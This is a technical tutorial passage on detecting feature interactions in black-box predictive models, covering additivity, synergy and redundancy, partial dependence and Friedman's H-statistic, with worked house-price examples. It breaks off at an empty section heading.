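# Detecting feature interactions in predictive models: telling synergy, redundancy and independence apart

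## Interaction, redundancy and independence: what the words mean

In statistics and machine learning, two features interact when the effect of one on a prediction depends on the value of the other. A feature is an input to a predictive model, such as the size of a house or a patient's age, and the target is the quantity the model estimates, such as a price or the risk of a disease. Many pairs of features do not interact, and each contributes to the estimate in the same way whatever the value of the other. Some features are useful only in combination with another feature, and some pairs carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. These differences matter when choosing which features to remove from a model. Removing one of two features that carry the same information barely changes the predictions, but removing one of a pair that is only useful together can make them much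 worse.

A reader can find all this in the formula of a linear regression with five terms. Most current models have no such formula. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a neural network may have millions of weights. To the user, such a model is a black box, a function $F$ that accepts any feature values and returns a number. The user can query it as often as the budget allows but cannot learn much by reading its trees or weights.

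Even when a model's parts are easy to read, they can mislead about which features interact. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, built models from short, understandable rules, such as one that combines age, marital status and renting to predict who goes to bars. They warned that a rule containing two features does not prove that the two interact, because other rules can cancel its effect. They therefore studied the whole function through its predictions, which works for any model.

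### Additivity

The baseline is a model in which nothing interacts. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, call a function additive if, for every move from one input point to another, the change in the output equals the sum of the changes that come from moving each feature alone. They prove that this holds exactly when the function is a sum of one-feature functions:

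$$g(x) = a_1(x_1) + a_2(x_2) + \dots + a_n(x_n)$$

The curves $a_i$ in an additive model can have any shape, not only straight lines, as long as each feature's curve stays the same whatever values the other features take.

Interaction is a departure from this. Friedman and Popescu say that $F$ has an interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$ if the difference that a change in $x_j$ makes to $F$ depends on the value of $x_k$. For numeric features they express this with the mixed derivative, which measures how the slope in one feature changes as the other moves:

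$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 F(x)}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

The expectation is over the data. Without the square, positive and negative values in different regions could cancel. For categorical features, differences between predictions replace the derivatives.

An equivalent definition needs no calculus. There is no interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$ if $F$ splits into two parts,

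$$F(x) = f_{\setminus j}(x) + f_{\setminus k}(x),$$

where $f_{\setminus j}$ does not involve $x_j$ and $f_{\setminus k}$ does not involve $x_k$. If such a split exists, differentiating by $x_j$ removes one part and differentiating by $x_k$ removes the other, so the mixed derivative is zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope in $x_j$ does not involve $x_k$. Integrating that slope along $x_j$ gives a function without $x_k$, plus a constant of integration that can depend on anything except $x_j$.

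Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) give the example $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$ in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. In this function, $x_1$ interacts with both $x_2$ and $x_3$. But $x_2$ and $x_3$ do not interact with each other, even though both interact with $x_1$, because the function is the sum of a term without $x_3$ and a term without $x_2$.

Features can interact without being multiplied together. Borgonovo and colleagues give a function that equals $\sin(x_1)+\sin(x_2)$ when $x_1$ is negative and $\sin(x_1)+\sin(2x_2)$ otherwise. Each branch is additive, but the function as a whole is not, because raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.48 when $x_1$ is negative and 0.84 otherwise. Decision trees produce interactions in the same way, by splitting the data into regions and treating each one differently.

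### One interaction, several numbers

The chapter *Feature Interaction* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* has an example small enough to work by hand, in which two models predict a house's price from its location and size.

| Location | Size | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
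| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In Model A, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, so the model is additive. In Model B, the difference is 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. Molnar breaks Model B's highest price, 400,000, into 150,000 for the base, 50,000 for the good location, 100,000 for the size and 100,000 for the interaction.

The value of the interaction depends on which house we count from, even though the predictions stay the same. It is +100,000 if we count from a small house in a bad location. If we count from a big house in a bad location, the base is 250,000, a good location adds 150,000 and a small size subtracts 100,000. Without an interaction, a small house in a good location would therefore cost 300,000. Its predicted price is 200,000, so the interaction is now −100,000. The +100,000 therefore doesn't show that the interaction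 matters as much as size does.

Averaging removes the need for a reference house. Suppose the four kinds of house are equally common. The average price in Model B is then 250,000. Good locations average 300,000 and bad ones 200,000, so location adds or subtracts 50,000. Big houses average 325,000 and small ones 175,000, so size adds or subtracts 75,000. These effects alone would put a big house in a good location at 375,000. It costs 400,000, and the extra 25,000 is the interaction. The interaction is also +25,000 for a small house in a bad location, and −25,000 for the other two kinds. The double difference, 400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000, is the same however the effects are counted. Averaging spreads it evenly over the four kinds of house.

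The general form of this bookkeeping is the functional decomposition, which writes a prediction function as a constant, one-feature effects, two-feature effects and so on:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

Ten features give 1,024 terms. As the companion chapter *Functional Decomposition* explains, the terms are not unique without further rules, because anyone can shift an effect from the one-feature terms into the two-feature terms and leave the sum as it was. For statistically independent features the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance for functions) settles the matter by averaging:

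$$f_0 = E[F],\qquad f_j = E[F\mid x_j]-f_0,\qquad f_{jk} = E[F\mid x_j,x_k]-f_j-f_k-f_0$$

Every term except the constant then averages to zero, no two terms correlate, and their variances add up to the variance of $F$. In Model B, counting in thousands, the variances are 50² = 2,500 for location, 75² = 5,625 for size and 25² = 625 for the interaction, for a total of 8,750. The interaction, which looked as large as the size effect, accounts for 7 percent of the variance. Friedman's H-statistic, covered in the next section, is a share of this kind. When features are dependent, a more careful construction is needed, called the pure interaction.

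Averaging also removes a distinction that many people would expect an interaction term to show. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compares two functions of two yes/no features: AND, which gives 1 only if both are on, and OR, which gives 1 if at least one is. AND seems to be a clear case of synergy, and OR a clear case of two features that can stand in for each other. Yet when all four combinations are equally common, the two functions have the same interaction term except for its sign. In AND it is plus 0.25 where the features agree and minus 0.25 where they differ, and in OR the signs are reversed. The rest of each function is a constant plus one-feature effects.

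A negative interaction at a particular point is not by itself evidence of redundancy, even inside the model. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that OR with both features on and AND with one feature off have the same negative interaction value. In the OR case the features substitute for each other, while in the AND case one feature has no effect because the other fails to meet a condition.

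### Dependence is something else

Two features are dependent when knowing one changes what to expect of the other, and correlation is the most familiar form of dependence. House size and location may well be dependent in real towns. Dependence is a property of the data, not of the function, so Model A is additive whether or not the big houses cluster in the good locations. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that neither correlation nor interaction between two variables implies the other. For example, suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match (the XOR function). The coins are independent, but they interact, because whether turning one over raises or lowers the target depends on how the other landed.

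The word "interaction" has two meanings in this field. Borgonovo and colleagues trace them to two traditions in statistics, one of which treats interaction as a failure of additivity and the other as a form of statistical dependence. Sorokina and colleagues stress in a footnote that interaction and dependence are "completely unrelated", and they cite Jakulin and Bratko as authors who use "interaction" for both. In *Testing the Significance of Attribute Interactions*, Jakulin and Bratko (2004) work with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. They say that two variables are in a "2-way interaction" when their mutual information is not zero, which Sorokina and colleagues would call dependence. For two features and a label, Jakulin and Bratko use the term 3-way interaction, and they interpret a positive value as synergy and a negative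 one as redundancy. From here on, interaction means non-additivity only.

### What features predict alone and together

Synergy and redundancy are about prediction, so they call for a measure of how well a set of features predicts the target. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use explained variance. For a target $Y$ and a set of features $S$,

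$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - E\big[(Y - E[Y\mid X_S])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_S]\big)$$

Here $E[Y\mid X_S]$ is the best prediction of $Y$, by squared error, from the features in $S$ alone, and $v(S)$ is the part of the variance of $Y$ that this prediction explains. This leads directly to a common importance score, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which is the explained variance lost when a model trained on all the features is retrained without feature $j$.

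With two features, the comparison that matters is between $v(1,2)$ and $v(1)+v(2)$.

Two features are synergistic if the pair explains more than the sum of what each explains separately. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, give the example of latitude and longitude as predictors of elevation, since neither can determine the height of a place without the other. If the pair explains less than the sum, the features are redundant. Their example is a distance in kilometres and the same distance in miles. Each explains everything that the two explain together, so adding the separate amounts counts it twice. A child's age and height are partly redundant. If the pair explains exactly the sum, the contributions are independent, as in Model A when size and location are unrelated. There, again in thousands, size explains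 2,500, location 625 and the two together 3,125.

LOCO scores can be confusing without this comparison. Distance in kilometres and distance in miles both score zero, because the retrained model can use the other, although either one alone would be an excellent predictor. König and colleagues show a milder case with house prices. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but predict well together, while proximity to the ocean is useful alone but replaceable, because the coordinates already determine it.

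König and colleagues prove that $v(1,2)$ equals $v(1)+v(2)$ whenever the features are statistically independent and the best predictor is additive. If the features are independent but the best predictor is not additive, the surplus, $v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)$, is the variance of the interaction term. For Model B, the surplus is 8,750 − 2,500 − 5,625 = 625, which matches the functional ANOVA.

This correspondence fails when the features are dependent. Suppose a town has Model A's prices and as many big houses as small, with 80 percent of the big houses in good locations and 80 percent of the small ones in bad locations. Size alone now explains 4,225 and location alone 3,025, since each partly stands in for the other, but together they explain only 4,625. The features are heavily redundant even though the price rule is additive. If instead 80 percent of the big houses are in bad locations and 80 percent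 of the small ones in good locations, houses in good locations are slightly cheaper on average, because most of them are small. Location alone then explains 25, size alone 1,225, and the two together 1,625, which is more than the sum of the separate amounts, without any interaction. The effects of interaction and dependence can also cancel out. A section below covers this problem, which König and colleagues address.

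Model A's four predictions are identical in all these towns. Querying the model can therefore reveal non-additivity, but detecting redundancy between size and location also requires information about which houses exist. This helps explain why the two have mostly had separate tools. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) lists SHAP interaction values, which split a single prediction among pairs of features, as a tool for synergy, and mutual information and the clustering of interchangeable predictors as tools for redundancy.

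### The model and the data

How a model uses its inputs is a different question from what the features reveal about the target. Suppose three models predict travel time from a distance recorded in both kilometres and miles. The first uses only the kilometres, the second converts the miles to kilometres and averages the two figures, and the third multiplies the kilometres by the converted miles and takes the square root, which is an interaction. All three give the same answer on every real trip. Testing them with 10 kilometres and 50 miles gives three different results, each true of its own model, but the features duplicate each other in the data whichever model is used.

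Friedman and Popescu recognized that their method finds interactions in the fitted model, while the analyst usually cares about the true relationship. When features are strongly correlated, a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls studying the model "model audit" and studying the true relationship "scientific inference", and argues that current interpretation methods conflate them. Both are legitimate. A bank that must explain how its credit model treats an applicant needs an audit, whatever the true causes of default. A biologist who fits a model to learn about a disease needs scientific inference, and the peculiarities of one fitted model are of little use.

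Explained variance and LOCO are meant to answer questions about the data, since they refer to the best predictor rather than to any given model. In practice, someone has to train that predictor, and *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) cautions that LOCO depends on the class of models chosen and suggests repeating the analysis with several. Oh, by contrast, uses "redundant" to describe what happens inside a model when the other features already produce the effect that a feature would have had, as in OR. Two coin flips fed into an OR are redundant in this sense, even though they are statistically independent.

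### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. If $F = x_1x_2$ and both features are positive, they interact in $F$, but $\log F = \log x_1 + \log x_2$ is additive. Model A is additive in money, because size adds 100,000 everywhere, but it has an interaction on a logarithmic scale, because size adds 50 percent in a good location and 67 percent in a bad one. A model in which both features matter cannot be additive on both scales. Let the base price be $c$ and let the two features add $a$ and $b$. Additivity on the log scale would require $c(c+a+b)$ to equal $(c+a)(c+b)$, but the two differ by $ab$, which is zero only if one of the features has no effect.

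The result of a significance test for interaction can also depend on the scale of the outcome. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 points in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two features and noise. A regression on the logarithm gives an interaction coefficient of −0.018, with a p-value of 0.57. A regression on the raw outcome gives a significant interaction in the same data.

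Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In their lung cancer example, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, people with only heavy asbestos exposure had 10.2 times and people with both had 43.1 times. The last figure would be 30.9 if the effects added and 221.3 if they multiplied. The observed risk is therefore somewhat above additive, though not significantly, and far below multiplicative. The additive scale is the useful one for public health because it measures extra cases. On that scale, smoking adds about as many cases among asbestos workers as among everyone else, so the argument for a special anti-smoking programme for them is weak. This conclusion is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval around 43.1 runs from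 20.1 to 88.6.

Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves order, because the effect reverses direction and such a rescaling can't turn an increase into a decrease. In another of their examples, one type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (1.54 times) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67 times). Berrington de González and Cox advise against treating such reversals as the only real interactions, since they are rare and removable interactions can matter a lot. They also advise against choosing a scale nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction.

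Interactions in classifiers are usually measured in either the probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two cues that support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Suppose removing the other also lowers the log-odds by 1.7 and the effects add on that scale. Removing both then leaves log-odds of 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. The first removal lowers the probability by 0.05 and the second by 0.19. The double difference is about −0.15 in probability, which an analyst could easily take for redundancy, but exactly zero in log-odds.

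## Partial dependence and Friedman's H-statistic

The functional ANOVA splits Model B's prices into separate effects and an interaction by averaging over the four kinds of house. The same averaging works on any model we can query, even one with a hundred features and no readable formula. Statisticians call the resulting averages partial dependence. Friedman's H-statistic compares the partial dependence on two features jointly to the partial dependence on each one alone. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) uses the same idea, defining the interaction of a pair as any departure of its partial dependence surface from additivity.

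### Averaging out the other features

Let $x_s$ be the chosen features and $x_{\setminus s}$ all the others. The partial dependence of $F$ on $x_s$ is

$$F_s(x_s) = E_{x_{\setminus s}}\big[F(x_s, x_{\setminus s})\big],$$

the average prediction when the chosen features have the values $x_s$ and the others vary as they do in the data. With $N$ rows of data, the estimate is

$$\hat F_s(x_s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_s, x_{i\setminus s}).$$

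Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, set out the computation for one feature as a short loop, to which the H-statistic adds a final centring step:

1. Pick a value of the feature, such as "good" for location.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the feature's column with that value in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the copy and average its predictions.
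4. Repeat for the feature's other values, then subtract the average of the results over the data, so that the curve is centred on zero.

Suppose Model B predicts prices, in thousands, for a town with one house of each kind. With every location overwritten as "good", it predicts 400 for each of the two big houses and 200 for each of the two small ones, an average of 300. With every location overwritten as "bad", the average is 200. Centring subtracts the mean of 250, which gives +50 and −50. For a pair of features, the loop overwrites both columns. Model B has only two features, so nothing remains to average, and its joint partial dependence is the price list minus 250.

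Partial dependence differs from the average price of the houses that are actually in good locations. Suppose again that half the houses are big, and that 80 percent of the big houses are in good locations and 80 percent of the small ones are in bad locations. Houses in good locations then average 360, because most of them are big. The partial dependence for a good location is still 300, because the calculation moves every house to a good location, and half of all houses are small. This separates the effect of location from the effect of size. However, the model must predict prices for combinations of size and location that hardly exist in the town, which causes some of the problems covered in the next section.

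### Why separate effects add up

If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their single ones. The proof starts from the split in the previous section, $F(x) = f_{\setminus j}(x) + f_{\setminus k}(x)$, where $f_{\setminus j}$ does not involve $x_j$ and $f_{\setminus k}$ does not involve $x_k$. Fix $x_j$ and $x_k$ and average over everything else. The first part becomes a function of $x_k$ alone, $a(x_k)$, and the second a function of $x_j$ alone, $b(x_j)$, so

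$$F_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = a(x_k) + b(x_j).$$

Now fix only $x_j$. The first part does not involve $x_j$, so it averages to a constant, and the second still averages to $b(x_j)$. Hence $F_j(x_j) = b(x_j) + \text{constant}$, and by the same argument $F_k(x_k) = a(x_k) + \text{constant}$. Centring removes the constants and leaves

$$F_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = F_j(x_j) + F_k(x_k).$$

This argument does not require the features to be statistically independent, so a gap between the two sides always indicates an interaction in the model.

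The converse does not hold, because an interaction can average out. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) gives a function that contains the term $15(x_4+0.4)(x_5-0.6)(x_6+0.2)$. The coefficient of $x_4x_5$ in this term is $15(x_6+0.2)$, which is 33 when $x_6$ is 2 and −27 when $x_6$ is −2, so the two features interact strongly but in opposite directions. Because $x_6$ averages zero in the data, the coefficient of $x_4x_5$ in the pair's joint partial dependence is only 3, and the two features appear to act almost separately. If the constant 0.2 were zero, the interaction would vanish from the pair's partial dependence but remain in the model.

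### The H-statistics

Friedman and Popescu turn the gap into a share of variance. With all partial dependence functions centred, the statistic for a pair is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i\big[\hat F_{jk} - \hat F_j - \hat F_k\big]^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jk}^2}$$

Each function takes the feature values in row $i$, and the sums run over all rows of the data, so common combinations of values count for more than rare ones. The numerator sums the squared differences between the joint effect and the two separate effects added together, and the denominator sums the squared joint effect.

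For Model B, with the four kinds of house equally common, the calculation takes four rows (in thousands):

| Location | Size | Joint | Location alone | Size alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | +150 | +50 | +75 | +25 |
| good | small | −50 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| bad | big | 0 | −50 | +75 | −25 |
| bad | small | −100 | −50 | −75 | +25 |

The squared gaps add up to 4 × 625 = 2,500. The squared joint effects add up to 22,500 + 2,500 + 0 + 10,000 = 35,000. So $H^2$ = 2,500/35,000, about 0.07, the same 7 percent that the functional ANOVA gave.

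To find out whether a feature interacts with anything at all, Friedman and Popescu compare the full prediction with the partial dependence on $x_j$ plus the partial dependence on all the other features together:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_{i}\big[F(x_i) - \hat F_j(x_{ij}) - \hat F_{\setminus j}(x_{i\setminus j})\big]^2}{\sum_{i} F^2(x_i)}$$

$F$ is also centred here. This version averages out only $x_j$, so it does not lose interactions the way the pairwise version can. In Friedman's function above, it gives a clear signal for $x_4$ because of the three-way term.

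When three features are involved, the question is whether they act in separate pairs or all at once. If there is no joint effect of all three, their partial dependence is the sum of the three pairwise ones minus the three single ones, because adding the pairs counts each single effect twice. The statistic measures the departure from that:

$$H_{jkl}^2 = \frac{\sum_i\big[\hat F_{jkl} - \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_{jl} - \hat F_{kl} + \hat F_j + \hat F_k + \hat F_l\big]^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jkl}^2}$$

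The recommended procedure starts with $H_j$, the most general statistic, and moves to more specific ones that take more computation. $H_j$ is computed for each feature that matters to the model, and the features that interact with something are kept. For each of these, $H_{jk}$ is computed to find its partners. If a feature has more than one partner, $H_{jkl}$ shows whether the interactions are separate or joint.

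Friedman and Popescu followed this order on a data set of 506 neighbourhoods around Boston, using 13 features to predict median house value. Five features showed strong evidence of interaction: air pollution, number of rooms, distance to employment centres, pupil-teacher ratio and the percentage of lower-status residents. The number of rooms interacted with pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio. The percentage of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and with distance to employment centres. The three-way statistics showed no joint effects involving either the number of rooms or the percentage of lower-status residents. Interactions mattered only moderately in this data. The model's error was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for a model without interactions, on a scale where always guessing the median gives an error of 1.

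The R package *hstats* also computes, for the model as a whole, the share of the variance in its predictions that the single-feature effects together do not explain.

### Reading the values

An $H^2$ of 0 means that the separate effects account for the whole joint effect, and an $H^2$ of 1 means that they account for none of it. Suppose Model C prices big houses at 300 in a good location and 200 in a bad one, and small houses at 200 in a good location and 300 in a bad one. Good and bad locations both average 250, as do big and small houses, so both single-feature curves are flat. All the variation comes from the combination of size and location, and $H^2$ is 1.

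The H-statistic can exceed 1 when the features are dependent, so a value such as 1.3 can't be interpreted as a percentage. When the features are statistically independent, the separate effects and the interaction are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the joint effect, and the statistic can exceed 1 only through estimation error. When the features are dependent, the separate effects and the interaction can be negatively correlated across the rows in the data. They then partly cancel, and the joint effect can vary less than the interaction does.

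It also matters whether a publication gives $H$ or $H^2$. Model B's $H^2$ of 0.07 corresponds to an $H$ of 0.27, which can suggest a stronger interaction. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports $H$ values from 0.04 to 0.18 for six pairs of inputs to a neural network that estimates how much sunlight snow reflects. Squaring the largest value shows that interaction accounts for at most about 3 percent of the variance of any pair's joint effect, so the network is close to additive in these pairs.

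The denominator of the pairwise statistic contains only the pair's own effect, so $H_{jk}$ measures how much of that effect is interaction but not how much the interaction matters to the model. If Model B gains an independent third feature, such as a sea view, that raises or lowers every price by 200 with equal probability, the $H^2$ for location and size stays at 0.07. But the variance of the predictions rises from 8,750 to 48,750, so the interaction's 625 is only 1.3 percent of it.

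Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when only influential interactions matter. Friedman later defined interaction strength that way, as the standard deviation of the interaction term divided by that of the full function. *hstats* also offers an unnormalised version, the square root of the average squared gap. For Model B this is 25, in thousands, with or without the view. It is in the units of the prediction, which makes pairs easier to compare.

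There is no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) show in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* why a fixed cut-off would be risky. They simulated the survival of 3,000 patients with three features, of which only the first two interact, and computed the pairwise statistic at each point in time. For a Cox model, a standard survival regression, fitted without interaction terms, all values stayed close to zero. For a random survival forest, which is built from decision trees, the value for the interacting pair rose quickly to about 1. The forest also gave a positive value, below 0.25, for the first and third features, which do not interact in the simulation. An analyst who did not know this might well have reported a modest interaction. Friedman and Popescu address the problem by comparing each value with those from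 models fitted to artificial data without interactions, as the section on statistical tests describes.

For a classifier, H depends on whether the analyst uses probabilities or log-odds, because partial dependence functions average whichever output is chosen. *Feature Interaction* allows probabilities. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses log-odds for both partial dependence and H when the outcome is binary, and *Beyond Interaction Scores* also uses log-odds. Log-odds is the better default for studying what structure a model has learned, since two cues that add up in log-odds show an interaction in probability only because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

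H is a single number and doesn't show what an interaction looks like, so the usual next step is to plot the partial dependence. Friedman fitted a model to 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The strongest pairwise interaction was between the hour and whether the day was a working day. Plotting the partial dependence on the hour separately for the two kinds of day shows that only on working days do rentals drop sharply after 8 a.m. and stay low until 5 p.m.

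### Friedman and Popescu's simulation

To test the statistics against a known truth, Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 rows with 100 features, each taking one of ten values from 0 to 0.9 at random. The target depended on only eight of them:

$$F^*(x) = 9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7-x_8)$$

The first term is a three-way interaction, because it is large only when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all high. The second is a two-way interaction, because $e^{-2(x_4-x_5)}$ is the product $e^{-2x_4}e^{2x_5}$. The other three features do not interact with any others. The effect of $x_6$ is strongly curved, and the effects of $x_7$ and $x_8$ are linear. The coefficients gave all eight features about the same overall influence. The added random noise had half the standard deviation of the target function.

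The fitted model was a rule ensemble with 351 terms. Allowing interactions reduced the average error in estimating the true function to 0.18, from 0.43 for a model with single-feature effects only, again on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the median.

Friedman and Popescu then computed the H-statistics for the first ten features, the eight real ones and two of pure noise, and subtracted each statistic's average over ten runs on artificial data without interactions. The results matched the formula. $H_j$ was high for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, somewhat lower for $x_4$ and $x_5$, and showed no evidence of interaction for $x_6$ to $x_{10}$, even though the response curved strongly in $x_6$. The pairwise statistics linked $x_1$ only to $x_2$ and $x_3$, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ only to each other. The three-way statistic for $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicated an interaction only with $x_3$.

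This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The features were statistically independent, there were 5,000 rows, and the interactions were strong. Friedman and Popescu note that real targets seldom have such a sharp division between strong interactions and none. Subtracting the values obtained from artificial data also helped, but many users of H skip that step because it requires refitting the model many times.

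### The cost, and how software reduces it

Computing H requires many predictions because it evaluates each partial dependence function at every row, and each evaluation averages predictions over every row. One function therefore requires $n^2$ predictions for $n$ rows. The formula for a pair of features contains three such functions, so it requires $3n^2$ predictions. The formula for one feature against the rest contains two, so it requires $2n^2$, plus the $n$ ordinary predictions. *Feature Interaction* reverses these figures, giving $2n^2$ for a pair and $3n^2$ for one against all, but the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of rows under either count.

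With 5,000 rows and 100 features that rarely repeat a value, one partial dependence function takes 25 million predictions. Computing $H_j$ for every feature takes 200 functions, or 5 billion predictions. Computing the pairwise statistic for all 4,950 pairs takes about 124 billion more, even if the software reuses the single-feature curves.

*hstats* reduces the number of predictions in two ways. By default, it samples 500 rows, so each function takes 250,000 predictions. It also computes pairwise statistics only for the features with the highest $H_j$, and its documentation suggests choosing roughly the square root of the number of features. In the example, that means 10 features and 45 pairs, and the total falls to about 61 million predictions. An approximate mode is twice as fast. On a boosted tree model of Miami-Dade house prices with six features, the default calculation takes two seconds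 on a laptop. Interactions account for 10 percent of the variance of that model's predictions. One of the strongest is between a house's age and its distance from the ocean, with age mattering less closer to the water.

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* notes that sampling raises the variance of the partial dependence estimates and therefore of H. The *hstats* documentation says the estimates are typically not very robust and recommends a larger sample where time allows. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to check whether the values are stable, which is worth doing before ranking pairs with similar values.

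Starting with $H_j$ saves even more time when the search extends to interactions of three or four features. Friedman estimated the computing time for simulated data with 30 features, of which ten affected the target and six took part in interactions. An exhaustive search for effects of up to four features would take about 36 days on a laptop, with 1,000 rows. Searching only the ten most important features would take about seven hours. Screening with an unnormalised $H_j$ found six interacting features and cut the time to about 30 minutes.

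Partial dependence can be computed faster for models built from decision trees. Each leaf of a tree is a set of conditions with a predicted price. A tree for Model B has four leaves, and its partial dependence for a good location is the price at "good and big" times the share of houses that are big, plus the price at "good and small" times the share that are small, or 400 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.5 = 300. These shares are the same whichever house is being evaluated, so a program can count them once and then look them up. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses this in its FastPD algorithm, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square.

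Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *Woodelf++*, speed this up further. They timed the methods on fraud data with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using 100 trees of depth at most six. Computing the joint partial dependence of all pairs, at five values per feature, would take an estimated 35 days with scikit-learn, the most widely used tool for the task. It took 130 seconds with an extended version of FastPD and 19 seconds with Woodelf++. Their program can also compute the interaction terms of every order at every row, which took 275 seconds on the same data. For a pair, such a term is

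$$\hat F_{jk}(x_j,x_k) - \hat F_j(x_j) - \hat F_k(x_k) + \text{the average prediction},$$

with uncentred functions. Apart from a constant, this is the gap that the numerator of $H_{jk}^2$ squares. For tree ensembles, then, there is little reason left to compute H on 500 rows.

An older shortcut for trees estimates the shares from the number of training rows that went down each branch, which can give the wrong partial dependence. In the town where 80 percent of the houses in good locations are big, the result depends on which feature the tree splits on first. If it splits on location, 80 percent of the rows on the "good" branch are big, so the shortcut gives 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = 360. If it splits on size, half the rows go each way, and the result is 300. Both trees make the same prediction for every house, but only 300 is the partial dependence. Liu and colleagues prove that this error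 can occur whenever features are dependent, and that more data does not necessarily remove it. Scikit-learn offers the shortcut as "recursion" and the exact method as "brute".

### Greenwell's alternative

Greenwell and colleagues start with a simple measure of a feature's importance, which is how much its partial dependence curve varies. A flat curve means the feature hardly matters. They measure the variation with the standard deviation of the curve for a numeric feature, and with the range of the curve divided by four for a categorical one.

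One method for detecting an interaction computes the joint partial dependence of the two features and holds the second feature at one of its values. This leaves a curve for the first feature, from which the method computes that feature's importance. It repeats this at each value of the second feature and takes the standard deviation of the importances, which is zero if the first feature is equally important at every value of the second. It then swaps the two features and averages the two standard deviations.

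In Model B, size moves the price by 200 in a good location and by 100 in a bad one, so its importance is 50 and 25, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Location moves the price by 150 for a big house and by 50 for a small one, so its importance is 37.5 and 12.5, and the standard deviation is again 17.7. The measure is therefore 17.7, in thousands. In Model A, it is zero, as it should be.

They tested the measure on a standard problem with ten independent features, of which five affect the target:

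$$Y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}$$

The only interaction is between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Their measure ranked this pair first for a neural network fitted to 500 simulated rows. They then fitted boosted trees to the same problem and computed both their measure and the H-statistic. Their measure again ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but the H-statistic, as implemented in the R package gbm, was highest for the pairs $(x_8,x_9)$ and $(x_7,x_{10})$, although none of those four features affects the target.

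Anyone who ranks pairs by $H_{jk}$ may run into this failure, because a pair of irrelevant features has a joint effect close to zero, and small fluctuations the model learned from noise can make up a large share of it. The comparison is weak evidence against H in general, though, because it uses one simulated problem and one fitted model, and it compares a measure in the units of the prediction with a ratio. Friedman and Popescu recommend looking only at features that matter to the model, which would have excluded all four irrelevant ones. When Friedman divided by the variation of the whole function, in the simulation with 30 features and 20,000 rows, every effect in the true formula appeared with substantial strength, and effects not in the formula had very low values or did not appear.

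Greenwell's measure can also miss interactions that H detects, because it compares how much one feature matters at different values of the other and ignores the direction of the effect. In Model C, size raises the price by 100 in a good location and lowers it by 100 in a bad one. Its importance is 25 in both places, so the standard deviation is zero, and the same holds for location. The measure is therefore zero, although the model contains only an interaction and $H^2$ is 1. It is useful as a second check on a ranking, but a zero does not show that two features act separately.

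### No sign, and nothing about shared information

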